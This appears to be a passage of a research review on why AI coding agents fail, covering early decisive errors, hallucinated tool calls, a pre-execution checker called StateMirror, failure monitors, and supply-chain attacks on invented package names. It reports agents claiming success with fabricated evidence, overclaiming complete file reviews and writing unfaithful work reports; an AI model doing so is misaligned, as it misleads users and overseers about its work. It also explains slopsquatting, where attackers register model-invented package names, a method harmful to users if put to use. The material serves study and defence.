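Zhao and colleagues compared seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran in three harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminal-Bench's own Terminus 2. With 240 tasks, these 21 combinations could have produced 5,040 runs, but 1,197 broke off or never finished. The researchers kept the 89 tasks that had runs from all 21 combinations, then dropped 75 runs that had not executed properly. Most of the runs (71.4%) came from an earlier project, *CodeTracer* (2026), which traces failures back to the turn that caused them.

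Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run and cited evidence for them. Two people then read each failed run in full and settled the final labels. Their agreement was 0.83 on the cause of the failure and at least 0.94 on its timing, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Both saw the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

The study may miss some hallucination loops because it leaves out runs that timed out, and an agent stuck in a loop is more likely to run out of time. Zhao and colleagues attribute the broken-off runs mainly to infrastructure problems, but the longest loops could still be missing. The study also covers only seven models, all from 2025.

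### Decisive error, lock-in and first visible sign

The annotators marked up to three points in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the mistake that determined the failure. It need not be the first mistake in the run.
- Lock-in is the turn after which the annotators saw no recovery.
- The first visible sign is the turn in which the environment first returned evidence of the failure. Some runs never had one.

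The median decisive error came in turn 7, the median lock-in around turn 12 and the median first sign around turn 16. The median failed run lasted 27 turns.

From these numbers, an agent would seem to have about five turns to repair its mistake. But the median window between decisive error and lock-in was only one turn. Both figures can be right, because the median of the differences is not the difference of the medians. Five invented runs show how this works:

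| Run | Decisive error in turn | Lock-in in turn | Turns between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| E | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| **Median** | **7** | **12** | **1** |

The medians of the first two columns are five turns apart, but no run has a gap of exactly five turns. Three runs become unrecoverable almost immediately, while two remain recoverable for a long time.

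The real runs were similarly uneven. In 39.1% of them, lock-in came in the same turn as the decisive error. Another 17.0% left one or two turns for a repair, and 43.9% left three or more. In 239 runs, about a fifth, there were more than ten turns for a repair.

Zhao and colleagues write that visible signs emerge around ten turns after the decisive error. That figure is the difference between two medians, so it doesn't measure the delay in a typical run. In some runs, visible signs appeared before lock-in, while the agent still had time to react to them.

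Lock-in is also judged in hindsight. It means that the agent did not recover, though Zhao and colleagues say recovery may still have been possible.

### A `cd` command that went nowhere

In one of the study's two worked examples, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository. In turn 2, it ran a command from the folder `/app` that was supposed to find the repository and `cd` into it. The command printed nothing. GPT-5 then made the decisive error of assuming that it was inside the repository, when it was still in `/app`.

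The paper describes this as a `cd` that failed silently. A failed `cd` normally prints an error, so the search more likely found no repository. The command would then have turned the empty search result into `.`, which stands for the current folder, and `cd .` succeeds without changing folders.

Lock-in came in turn 6, when GPT-5 began setting up the site. It wrote every page in the wrong folder, but nothing in turns 7 to 22 produced an error. In turn 23 it ran `git add -A` to record its work, and the command failed because the folder was not in a git repository. This was the first visible sign of the mistake, 17 turns after lock-in and 21 turns after the decisive error.

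Running `git status` in turn 3 should have exposed the mistake before GPT-5 had written a single page. (It did run two git commands in turn 6. These should also have failed outside a repository, but the published excerpt shows no output for them and doesn't explain why.)

Even in turn 23, GPT-5 could in principle have looked for the repository again and copied the finished pages into it.

### What caused the decisive errors

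Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by what triggered them:

| Category | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise: the agent acts on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| | It ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | It misreads command output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | It continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
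| | It acts before doing basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | It lacks knowledge of the field, tool or interface | 24.0% |
| | It chooses a reasonable strategy but can't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Something outside the agent blocks it | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

An error counts as epistemic if the information needed to avoid it was available but the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. In practice, "available" includes facts the agent would have had to look up, such as whether it was in a repository.

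In the study's other worked example, the false premise contradicts the evidence on the screen. Gemini, the model from the astropy run, had to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`, with certain access rights. It started with `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`, which uses `sudo` to run the command with administrator rights. The shell returned `sudo: not found`, meaning `sudo` wasn't installed, but Gemini concluded that it had no administrator rights.

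In turn 2 Gemini ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`. The shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeds. The output was again `sudo: not found`, so `mkdir` must have worked, and the folder Gemini needed now existed. But in turn 3 Gemini wrote that it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared` and tried `/tmp/srv/shared` instead. The same error appeared, and in turn 4 it wrote that it couldn't create directories in either place.

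Gemini finally built the shared folder in its own home directory, `/root`, and set the access rules there. Its last check listed those rules correctly, but for the wrong folder. `/root` belongs to the administrator account, so Gemini had almost certainly been running as the administrator from the start.

The 30.7% is the closest the study comes to a rate of invention, but it is only a rough measure. It can include wrong assumptions about what the user wants, and it may leave out calls to nonexistent library functions, which might be labelled as missing knowledge instead. The false-premise label also depends on how much checking one expects of a competent agent, since a more capable model might have routinely tested the same assumption.

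Epistemic errors were the largest category in all 21 combinations, from 44% of failures for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2. Claude's share was 57% in OpenHands, so the harness seems to affect this share too. It also affected success rates, with Gemini passing 19% of its runs in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in Terminus 2.

Newer models still tend to fail early on long tasks. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tested agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, on 20 long command-line tasks. Every agent passed fewer than 20%, and most failures came in the early stages of the tasks. The benchmark shows where the work broke down, but not which belief was wrong.

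Bug-fixing runs may fail differently. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 trajectories, including runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 60–69% of the failures in two of the harnesses, the agent found and edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. The most common pattern among these failures was that the agent reached the right code and then overwrote it or kept reworking it. These runs start well, so the early turns of Terminal-Bench runs may be a poor guide to how they fail.

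### What agents do after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted all of them by what the agent mainly did in the remaining turns, which they count as wasted:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted turns | Median turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
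| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem used the most resources. The agent detected an error but misidentified its cause, so each new repair failed to address it. Gemini's trouble with indentation in the astropy run would fit this category.

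Giving an agent more turns therefore helps little. In *CodeTracer*, raising the limit from 40 turns to at least 150 lifted Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 38.0% to 41.7%, while its average use per task grew from about 493,000 to 886,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-5's success rate stayed at 47.1%.

### How successful runs recover

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Error signals were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but agents in successful runs responded to at least one signal in 92% of cases, compared with 37% in failed runs.

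The gap between 92% and 37% probably overstates the difference in behavior. For failed runs, the researchers counted only responses before lock-in, and four in ten of these runs locked in during the same turn as the decisive error. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent had the whole run to respond.

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) reports a smaller gap from 1,805 runs of somewhat newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Agents recovered from 95.0% of errors in tasks they passed and 73.5% in tasks they failed. They made 2.09 errors per passed task and 2.71 per failed task. Snorkel AI sells training data and used a language model to label the errors, so its numbers are less reliable than Zhao's hand-checked ones, but the gap is in the same direction.

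In Snorkel AI's data, recovery depended heavily on the kind of error. Agents recovered from 96% of cases in which the system refused to execute a file, usually by changing the file's permissions. This error comes with a clear message and has a standard fix, both of which the agent lacks when a command returns empty output, as in the git example.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 turns, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should limit repair attempts that run longer than usual. But a strict 5-turn limit would be a mistake, because up to half of the successful recoveries took longer.

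### Invented premises and invented results

In 26% of the failed runs, or about 300, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence. The table above shows 15% because it counts only runs where faking was the main activity after lock-in. In 84% of the runs with fabricated evidence, the faking began at or after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that faking is a response to failure rather than a cause of it.

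*CodeTracer* similarly reports that, on tasks none of its five models could solve, agents often presented placeholder outputs as real results or made up evidence. The two studies share most of their Terminal-Bench runs, though, so this is not independent support.

At first sight, the finding conflicts with the astropy run, where Gemini invented a parent class in turn 4, long before it had failed at anything. The two kinds of invention play different roles:

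| | Invented premise | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A class, a folder or a missing permission | Passing tests or a finished file |
| When it enters | At or before the decisive error | Mostly at or after lock-in |
| What it does | Later turns build on it | It hides that the task is unfinished |
| Closest figure in Zhao's study | 30.7% of failed runs (false premise) | 26% of failed runs (fabricated success) |
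| How to expose it | Look at the file or folder | Compare the report with the harness's log |

A single run can contain both a false belief and faking. An agent might assume that a folder exists, build on that assumption until nothing works, and then report that everything works. The form of an invention isn't enough to tell which kind it is. In turn 7 of the astropy run, Gemini made up the output of a search. The output looked like a result, but it served as a premise because Gemini used the invented line number for its next edit.

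The timing is weaker evidence about causes than it seems. Zhao and colleagues place the median start of the faking at lock-in. Since only 16% of the cases began earlier, at least a third must have begun in the lock-in turn. In those cases, the faking may have caused the lock-in. An agent that fakes a result and stops looking for a real one has stopped trying to recover, so the annotators would mark that turn as lock-in.

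An agent can also make a false claim when it isn't stuck. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted into the models' contexts, and the tools all worked. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file.

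In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, it claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The models were recent. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 36 of its 100 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34.

These agents could have read the remaining files, but they skipped them and falsely claimed a complete review. They missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Most of the faking in Zhao's study instead hid work that had been tried and had failed.

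### Catching a failing run early

If many runs are lost by turn 12, a program that detected this could stop them or request human help. Zhao and colleagues tested this idea with a prefix monitor, a second model used to detect from only the beginning of a run whether lock-in has already happened. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor and gave it 2,659 beginnings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

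When the monitor raised an alarm about a run, it was right 82% of the time (its precision). But it found at most 28.8% of the locked-in runs (its recall). Its median lead time was zero, and it flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in. Recall depended on the cause of the failure and on how much the monitor knew about the task:

| Cause of the failure | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with its main requirements |
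|---|---|---|
| Environment problem | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Lack of ability | 12% | 30% |
| All failures | 18.2% | 28.8% |

The low numbers in the middle column are expected, because a monitor can't recognise an ignored requirement without knowing the requirements. False premises remain hard to detect even when the monitor has the requirements, probably because it reads the same text as the agent. In the git example, that text contained an empty output and a confident plan. A monitor that could run `git status` would have had much more evidence.

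Other researchers have reported far better scores for predicting failure, but these may mostly reflect how hard the tasks are. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* with two issues from the web framework Django. An agent tried each issue ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that rates every run of the second issue as riskier, without looking at the runs themselves, scores 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.50 among runs of the same issue.

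When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored 0.50–0.55. In their simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only once a monitor scored about 0.84–0.93.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, got the same result from 147,002 runs. After the first 20,000 tokens of a run, their predictors could not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, although 88% of the agents in the main dataset had already run tests. They also simulated stopping the runs that looked worst and restarting them within the same budget. In 216 of 224 settings, letting every run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost. The two studies share an author and a dataset of 67,074 runs, so they aren't fully independent.

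These results are compatible with Zhao's finding that decisive errors come early. Someone who knows how a run ended can identify a decisive error in turn 2, even if it still looked like an ordinary command when a predictor was applied at turn 5. Most of the predictors were also simple, such as counts of edits and error messages or a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But the results do make it less certain that a chance slip early in the run decides the outcome. Repeated attempts at the same task usually end the same way, so the agent may lack the ability or make the same false assumption each time. Zhao and colleagues had only one run per task for each combination of model and harness, which is too few to tell whether the early errors happened by chance.

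### Conflicts that the agent mentions and ignores

Sometimes the agent's own text contains the warning. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for runs in which an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict and then continues without resolving it. In one example, the agent had to recover database records from a log file. It wrote in turns 15, 25, 31 and 37 that the file didn't exist, and in turn 37 it also named a sensible alternative, working with the five records it had. In turn 38 it ran another integrity check on the same database.

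The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search 44 runs of a Qwen3.5 model on Terminal-Bench 2 for this pattern. Claude flagged 16 runs, and 15 of them (94%) had failed. Of the other 28 runs, 13 (46%) had failed.

This gap is large, but several things make it less convincing. Nobody checked by hand whether the flagged passages fit the definition. Counting words such as "but", "however" and "wait" separated failed from successful runs about as well: 90% of the runs with many such words failed, compared with 39% of the rest. When the researchers limited both methods to 16 flags, Claude flagged 15 runs correctly and the word count 14. With a Gemma model, 75% of flagged runs failed, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of 43.

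The flags also come late. In the flagged failures of the Qwen model, the first flag appeared after a median of 84% of the run, with nine reasoning steps left. Claude read each run to the end before flagging anything, so its performance during a live run is unknown. The method also can't find a false premise that the agent never doubts. In the published turns of the git example, for example, GPT-5 mentioned no conflict before git reported one.

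### Checking the final report

Invented results are easier to find than invented premises, because the claim is written down and the log often contains the evidence for or against it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions in SWE-chat and found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They did not select reports based on developer complaints, so the sample can include false reports that users believed.

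Yang and colleagues then built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the earlier record of the session. It scored 93% on macro-F1, which weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 80% when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. Both scores are measured against labels from human annotators, who counted a claim as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence, even if it might have been true.

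In one session, the user reported missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine that was supposed to create the tables discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user objected and it reread the routine.

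## 9,595 calls to files, modules and symbols that did not exist

A false premise is easiest to catch when it leads to a command that names something specific, such as a file to open or a class to import, because a program can check whether that thing exists before the command runs. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *StateMirror*. They first searched 4,398 older runs for calls that could not have worked and found 9,595.

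### One import with two conditions

Every call takes certain things for granted. Shan and colleagues write φ(a) for the set of conditions that an action a needs. The state s is the workspace just before the action, including its files, the current folder, the installed packages and the names each module offers. A probe ψ(p, s) looks up whether condition p holds in that state. The conditions that turn out to be false form the set

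H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false}

If this set contains anything at all, the action is a hallucinated tool call.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to run a script containing the line `from dvc import DVC`. The line needs two things to be true:

| Condition | Meaning | In the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| `importable(dvc)` | Python can find a package named `dvc` | True |
| `symbol_defined(dvc, DVC)` | The package offers something named `DVC` | False |

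The package exists, but its `__init__.py` neither defines `DVC` nor imports it from another file. The set H therefore contains the second condition, and running the script would raise an `ImportError`. The invented `safe_replace` in the invoice example fails the same way.

This definition depends only on the workspace, not on what the agent believed. If an agent tries `import numpy` only to check whether numpy is installed, and it isn't, the call counts as hallucinated under the formula.

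An agent can also hold a false belief that is not a condition of any call. In the astropy run, Gemini wrote at length about its invented `BaseWriter` class but never tried to import it. It mostly used `sed` on `html.py`, and `sed` only needs the file to exist, so H would have been empty for most of those calls.

### What went wrong in the 4,398 runs

The runs come from a public collection of 80,036 that the cloud company Nebius produced in 2024 with SWE-agent, a harness with its own commands for searching and editing files. Nebius describes the process in a blog post, *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful run per issue, which left 3,560 failed and 838 successful runs.

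A program first picked out calls that ended in a suspicious error. Two researchers then read each one in context, and a third settled their disagreements. The count therefore excludes calls that rested on a false assumption but caused no error.

At least one hallucinated call appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Among these affected runs, the failed ones averaged 5.3 such calls and the successful ones 3.1.

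| What the call got wrong | Share of the 9,595 calls |
|---|---|
| A path in one of SWE-agent's own commands | 36.2% |
| A file, path or current folder in another command | 7.2% |
| A module or package that Python could not import | 24.5% |
| A function, attribute or other name that failed when the code ran | 17.5% |
| The arguments of a SWE-agent command | 12.7% |
| The open file or line range in SWE-agent's editor | 2.0% |

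Wrong paths make up 43.3% of the total and wrong Python names 41.9%. Most of the rest are misused commands. In one case, an agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200, but the command treated `100` as a filename.

About half of the errors came from SWE-agent's own commands, so the mix would look different in a harness that offers only a shell.

To measure how many turns and tokens agents needed to recover, the researchers followed 1,606 episodes that began with an ordinary command. In 1,120 of them, the agent successfully ran the intended command with the right file or name, after a median of 3 turns and 22,400 tokens.

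In the other 30.3%, the agent never retried the call. Shan and colleagues write that these runs continued for a median of 18 more turns and then failed. The abandoned call didn't necessarily cause the failure. An agent that learns a package is missing may do better to work without it, and the run may then fail for another reason.

### Failed runs are nearly twice as long

The gap between 46.6% and 32.3% makes it look as if hallucinated calls cause failure. But failed runs also contain more calls, so they have more chances to go wrong. The paper's totals make it possible to compare the rates per call:

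| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 3,560 | 838 |
| Calls | 107,308 | 13,493 |
| Calls per run | 30.1 | 16.1 |
| Hallucinated calls | 8,760 | 835 |
| Hallucinated calls per run | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of calls that were hallucinated | 8.2% | 6.2% |

The difference per call is much smaller. If failed runs had the same 6.2% hallucination rate as successful ones, their 30.1 calls would include 1.9 hallucinated ones, so their greater length would account for nearly 60% of the gap between 1.0 and 2.5. This split is rough because each hallucinated call also makes a run longer.

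Most of the remaining gap comes from just 101 runs in which agents had trouble with SWE-agent's command format. These runs contain all the calls with wrong arguments, 1,206 from failed runs and 14 from successful ones. Without these calls, the rates are 7.0% for failed runs and 6.1% for successful ones, so successful agents got paths and names wrong almost as often per call as failed ones did.

In many of the failed runs, the agent never opened a correct file. According to Nebius, it opened at least one in only 40% of the failed runs in the full collection, compared with 83% of the successful ones. An agent that never opens the file with the bug is unlikely to fix it, even if every path it types exists.

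### From Llama and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.8

The models behind these runs were weak by current standards. Nebius mostly used its own fine-tuned versions of the open models Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, especially in the later rounds of data collection. *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, a later Nebius post, also lists Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the starting points.

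Nebius trained each new version of the model on successful runs from earlier ones, after removing runs with wrong folders, malformed commands or endless repetition, because a model trained on such mistakes learns to copy them. A model trained on the finished data solved 19.2% of a 50-task sample from SWE-bench Verified. About 17% of runs in the whole collection succeeded. Nebius also ran the models at temperatures up to 1.2. Higher temperatures make word choice more random and may have produced additional wrong names.

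Shan and colleagues later tested a much newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, in SWE-agent. On 385 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, StateMirror checked 3,829 calls and flagged 50 (1.3%), of which 46 then failed as predicted. Alibaba Cloud reports that this model's predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, solves 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

The older rate of about 8% and the newer rate of 1.3% are not directly comparable, because they were measured in different ways. The older rate comes from people who read error messages. The newer one comes from StateMirror, a program that misses some hallucinated calls. In successful runs from the old collection, it found only 53% of them. If it missed a similar share in the new runs, the real rate there would be about 2.3%.

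The newer figure may also leave out some of the agent's calls. It works out to ten calls per task, while affected runs in another of the paper's experiments with the same model averaged 56 turns. The older and newer figures also come from different issues. Qwen3.8 probably invents fewer paths and names than the 2024 models did, but measuring the difference would require a test on the same issues with the same annotators.

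### How StateMirror checks a call

StateMirror sits between the model and the harness and checks each call in four steps:

1. It converts the call to a standard form with the command, its arguments and the current folder. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror also reads the script.
2. It works out the conditions. For `python reproduce.py` in the folder `/repo`, the file `/repo/reproduce.py` has to exist, and Python has to be able to import the modules that the script names.
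3. It looks up each condition in the workspace without running the command or changing anything. If it can't tell whether a condition holds, it lets the call through.
4. It reports any false condition, such as "the package `dvc` has no `DVC`".

The program can either log this warning or block the call and ask the model for another one. It blocks a call only if the call needs the missing file, module or symbol to work. A command that creates a file, for example, doesn't need the file to exist.

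The researchers tested StateMirror on 2,508 calls from failed runs of four coding agents. Human annotators had labelled 1,401 of these calls as hallucinated. Three language models judged the same calls:

| Method | Hallucinated calls found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1,011 | 64 | 94% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 624 | 185 | 77% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 749 | 330 | 69% | 53% |
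| Codex 5.6 Sol | 759 | 427 | 64% | 54% |

The models had to judge from a description of the repository and a summary of earlier edits, and they couldn't look anything up. The comparison is therefore better evidence that checking the repository helps than that programs outperform models. A model with a shell might do far better, but it would be slow. StateMirror took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per call, while the models took 14 to 18 seconds.

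The paper's main comparison uses F1, which combines precision and recall. StateMirror scored 0.82 and the best model 0.60. But more than half of the test calls were hallucinated, so a program that flagged every call would score 0.72 and beat all three models. False alarms are more informative, since a tool that often blocks valid commands would be a nuisance.

Most of the 390 calls that StateMirror missed got past it in the first two steps, for instance because the condition was hidden in a command-line option or an argument to a library function. It also can't predict every error that depends on values that exist only at runtime.

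### Fewer tokens, but 48 of 79 tasks either way

A specific warning is usually enough to correct a call. In a test with 100 hallucinated calls, agents that received StateMirror's warning replaced 95 of them with calls that didn't have the same problem. In four of the five failures, the agent guessed a similar name that the package didn't offer either. Seven of the 95 replacements introduced a different false condition.

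Shan and colleagues also tested whether the correction helps with the whole task, which matters more. Of 475 Qwen3.8 runs, 79 contained a hallucinated call that StateMirror could block. The researchers replayed each of these runs up to that call, blocked it and let the agent continue.

| Average per task | Warnings only logged | Calls blocked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent time | 739 seconds | 623 seconds | −15.8% |
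| Turns | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 | −11.8% |
| **Tasks solved** | **48 of 79** | **48 of 79** | **None** |

These savings apply to one run in six. If the other runs used about as many tokens, the saving across all 475 runs would be roughly 2%.

With only 79 tasks, the experiment could easily miss a small effect on success. Blocking might also have helped some tasks and harmed others, leaving the totals equal. But a large benefit would be surprising, because the environment would have reported most of these errors anyway. Without StateMirror, the agent runs `from dvc import DVC` and reads the `ImportError` in the same turn. The warning gives the agent much the same information a little earlier and more clearly.

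While working on a Django issue, the agent tried to run tests from `django/db/models/fields/tests.py`, which didn't exist. StateMirror blocked the command, and the agent looked through the test folder and found the right program, `tests/runtests.py`. An ordinary "file not found" message might well have led to the same search.

The false beliefs that ruined the runs described in earlier sections were harder to detect. When GPT-5 built a website in the wrong folder, its file commands worked because the folder existed. StateMirror can check that a folder exists, but it can't detect that the agent thinks it is in a different one.

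A harness could check such a belief only if the agent wrote it down before acting, and the agent would still have to identify which of its assumptions mattered.

### Package names that an attacker can make real

A wrong name causes an error only if nothing with that name exists. It is usually safe to assume this for files in a private repository, but not for public packages, because anyone can upload a package to PyPI, the main registry for Python, or npm, the main one for JavaScript.

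An attacker can ask a model for code many times, note which packages it invents, and upload malware under one of those names. When the model later suggests the same name to someone else, the install command succeeds and the malware runs. This attack is called slopsquatting, a word *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection* credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) adds that Andrew Nesbitt popularised it on Mastodon.

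A coding agent invented a package called `starlette-reverse-proxy`. When researchers at the security company Trend Micro tried to install it, the command failed because PyPI had no package by that name. If an attacker had registered the name first, the same command could have compromised the whole system.

The best-known measurement of invented packages is from 2024, when Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. According to the summary in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

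Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The rate ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had caught up with the commercial ones at 4.8%. The commercial models had hardly improved on GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024, also at 3.6%. None of the five could look anything up, so the rates don't describe agents that can search a registry.

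These numbers come from a November 2026 revision that checked every name against the live registries. The revision lowered each model's rate by about a fifth, largely because earlier versions had counted some correct code as invented. In Python, an import name can differ from the package name, as with `skimage`, which is installed as `scikit-image`.

All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once.

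Within about six months, someone had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented package names, or 1.1%. One of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and defenders also register names to stop attackers from using them. But at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) used a classifier to check 823 package suggestions from coding models that run on a user's own computer. The classifier flagged 179 of them (22%) as suspicious. Half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI. The others existed but had unusual metadata, and the paper describes them as squats or low-quality lookalikes. The most frequent was `pil`, which resembles the import name of the image library Pillow. A model that suggests `pil` has probably confused the two names, which is dangerous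 only if the package with the wrong name is harmful.

### An invented command in 237 repositories

An invented name can also spread from one agent to others. In Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*,

 the best-documented case has a first-hand witness. Charlie Eriksen works for the security company Aikido, and he traced one such name to its source and registered it himself.

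The name `react-codeshift` looks like a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It first appeared on 17 October 2025, when a developer added 47 model-written skills to a public repository. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent follows to do a task. At least two of these skills included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`, a command that downloads a package from npm and executes it.

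Other developers copied the repository, and one translated the skill into Japanese. By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the command. He published an empty package, so no one was harmed.

The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated scanners download everything new, and then one to four a day for the next five days. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents following the skill, since unused packages normally drop to zero. That is plausible, but the counts don't show whether an agent or a curious person downloaded it. The copies in 237 repositories are much better evidence that the name spread.

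Agents also invent the names of skills. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, sent 15,000 requests for skills to 12 setups, eight of them agents. On average, 36.9% of the distinct names that an agent recommended did not exist in any registry or on GitHub. Across all setups, the rates ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%. These rates count each name once, however often a setup recommended it, so they aren't comparable with Churilov's share of package mentions.

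Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented name in 7.8 out of 10 attempts, which makes it easy for an attacker to choose a name to register.

### Looking names up and linting the code

Yuan and colleagues also tested remedies. Giving the model relevant entries from a collection of real skills before it answered (retrieval) reduced the share of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%. Asking the model to review its own answer reduced it only to 33.2%. This fits their finding that a model asked whether a skill name was real was right 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

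Retrieval made the agents safer mainly by making them answer less often. Even the best-protected agent named the right skill only about one time in six. A coding agent is often better off with no answer than a wrong one, because it can write a small function itself instead of installing a package for it.

The agent also has to look in the right place. Most of the setups already had web search and instructions to use it, but a web search for `visual-studio-code` finds thousands of pages about the code editor, which don't show whether a skill of that name exists. To check a package, the agent has to query the registry, and to check a class in the current project, it has to read the source code. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* reports that validation tools reduce but don't eliminate invented package names in coding agents.

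Documentation can be wrong too. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official documentation for MikroORM, a database library, which told users to run `npx mikro-orm-esm` even though no such package existed. An agent that looked up the command would have found it there and had good reason to trust it.

A linter reads code without running it and flags likely mistakes, so a harness can run one after every edit. In the StateMirror tests, a simple linter found only 35 of the 1,401 hallucinated calls and raised 131 false alarms. It looked for problems within the code itself, such as undefined names, and did not compare imports with the workspace.

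In the invoice example, such a linter would report no error, because `dates.py` imports `safe_replace` before using it. It would have to open `billing/utils.py` to detect that the helper is missing. Linters that follow imports through a project can do this, and they should catch many more invented names than the one Shan and colleagues tested.

None of these existence checks protects against a package name that an attacker has already registered. StateMirror would find the package installed, and a registry lookup would confirm that it is available. Eriksen therefore recommends checking who published a package as well as whether it exists. A team can also let its agents install only packages from an approved list, so that a person has to approve any new name, invented or not.

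## How many real issues strong models fail, and how much of it is due to invention

When StateMirror blocked hallucinated calls, the agents finished sooner but solved no more tasks, so invention may explain fewer failures than its frequency suggests. Estimating the share of failures it causes requires knowing how often strong models fail, and the published scores are an unreliable measure of that.

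### From 67% to about 80%

According to Surge AI's account of the astropy run, the best model of 2025 solved about 67% of SWE-bench issues with only a shell. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the highest score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Smaller models such as Qwen3.6-27B score nearly as high.

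Developers choose their own harness for such figures, and some leave out issues that don't run reliably on their machines. GPT-5's score, for example, covers 477 of the 500 issues. The research institute Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself, using 484 issues and normally the same simple harness for every model. Its scores rose significantly when it upgraded the harness, the environments and the token limits in February 2026.

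Many developers have moved to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. That article is a machine-written summary, so it is a weak source.

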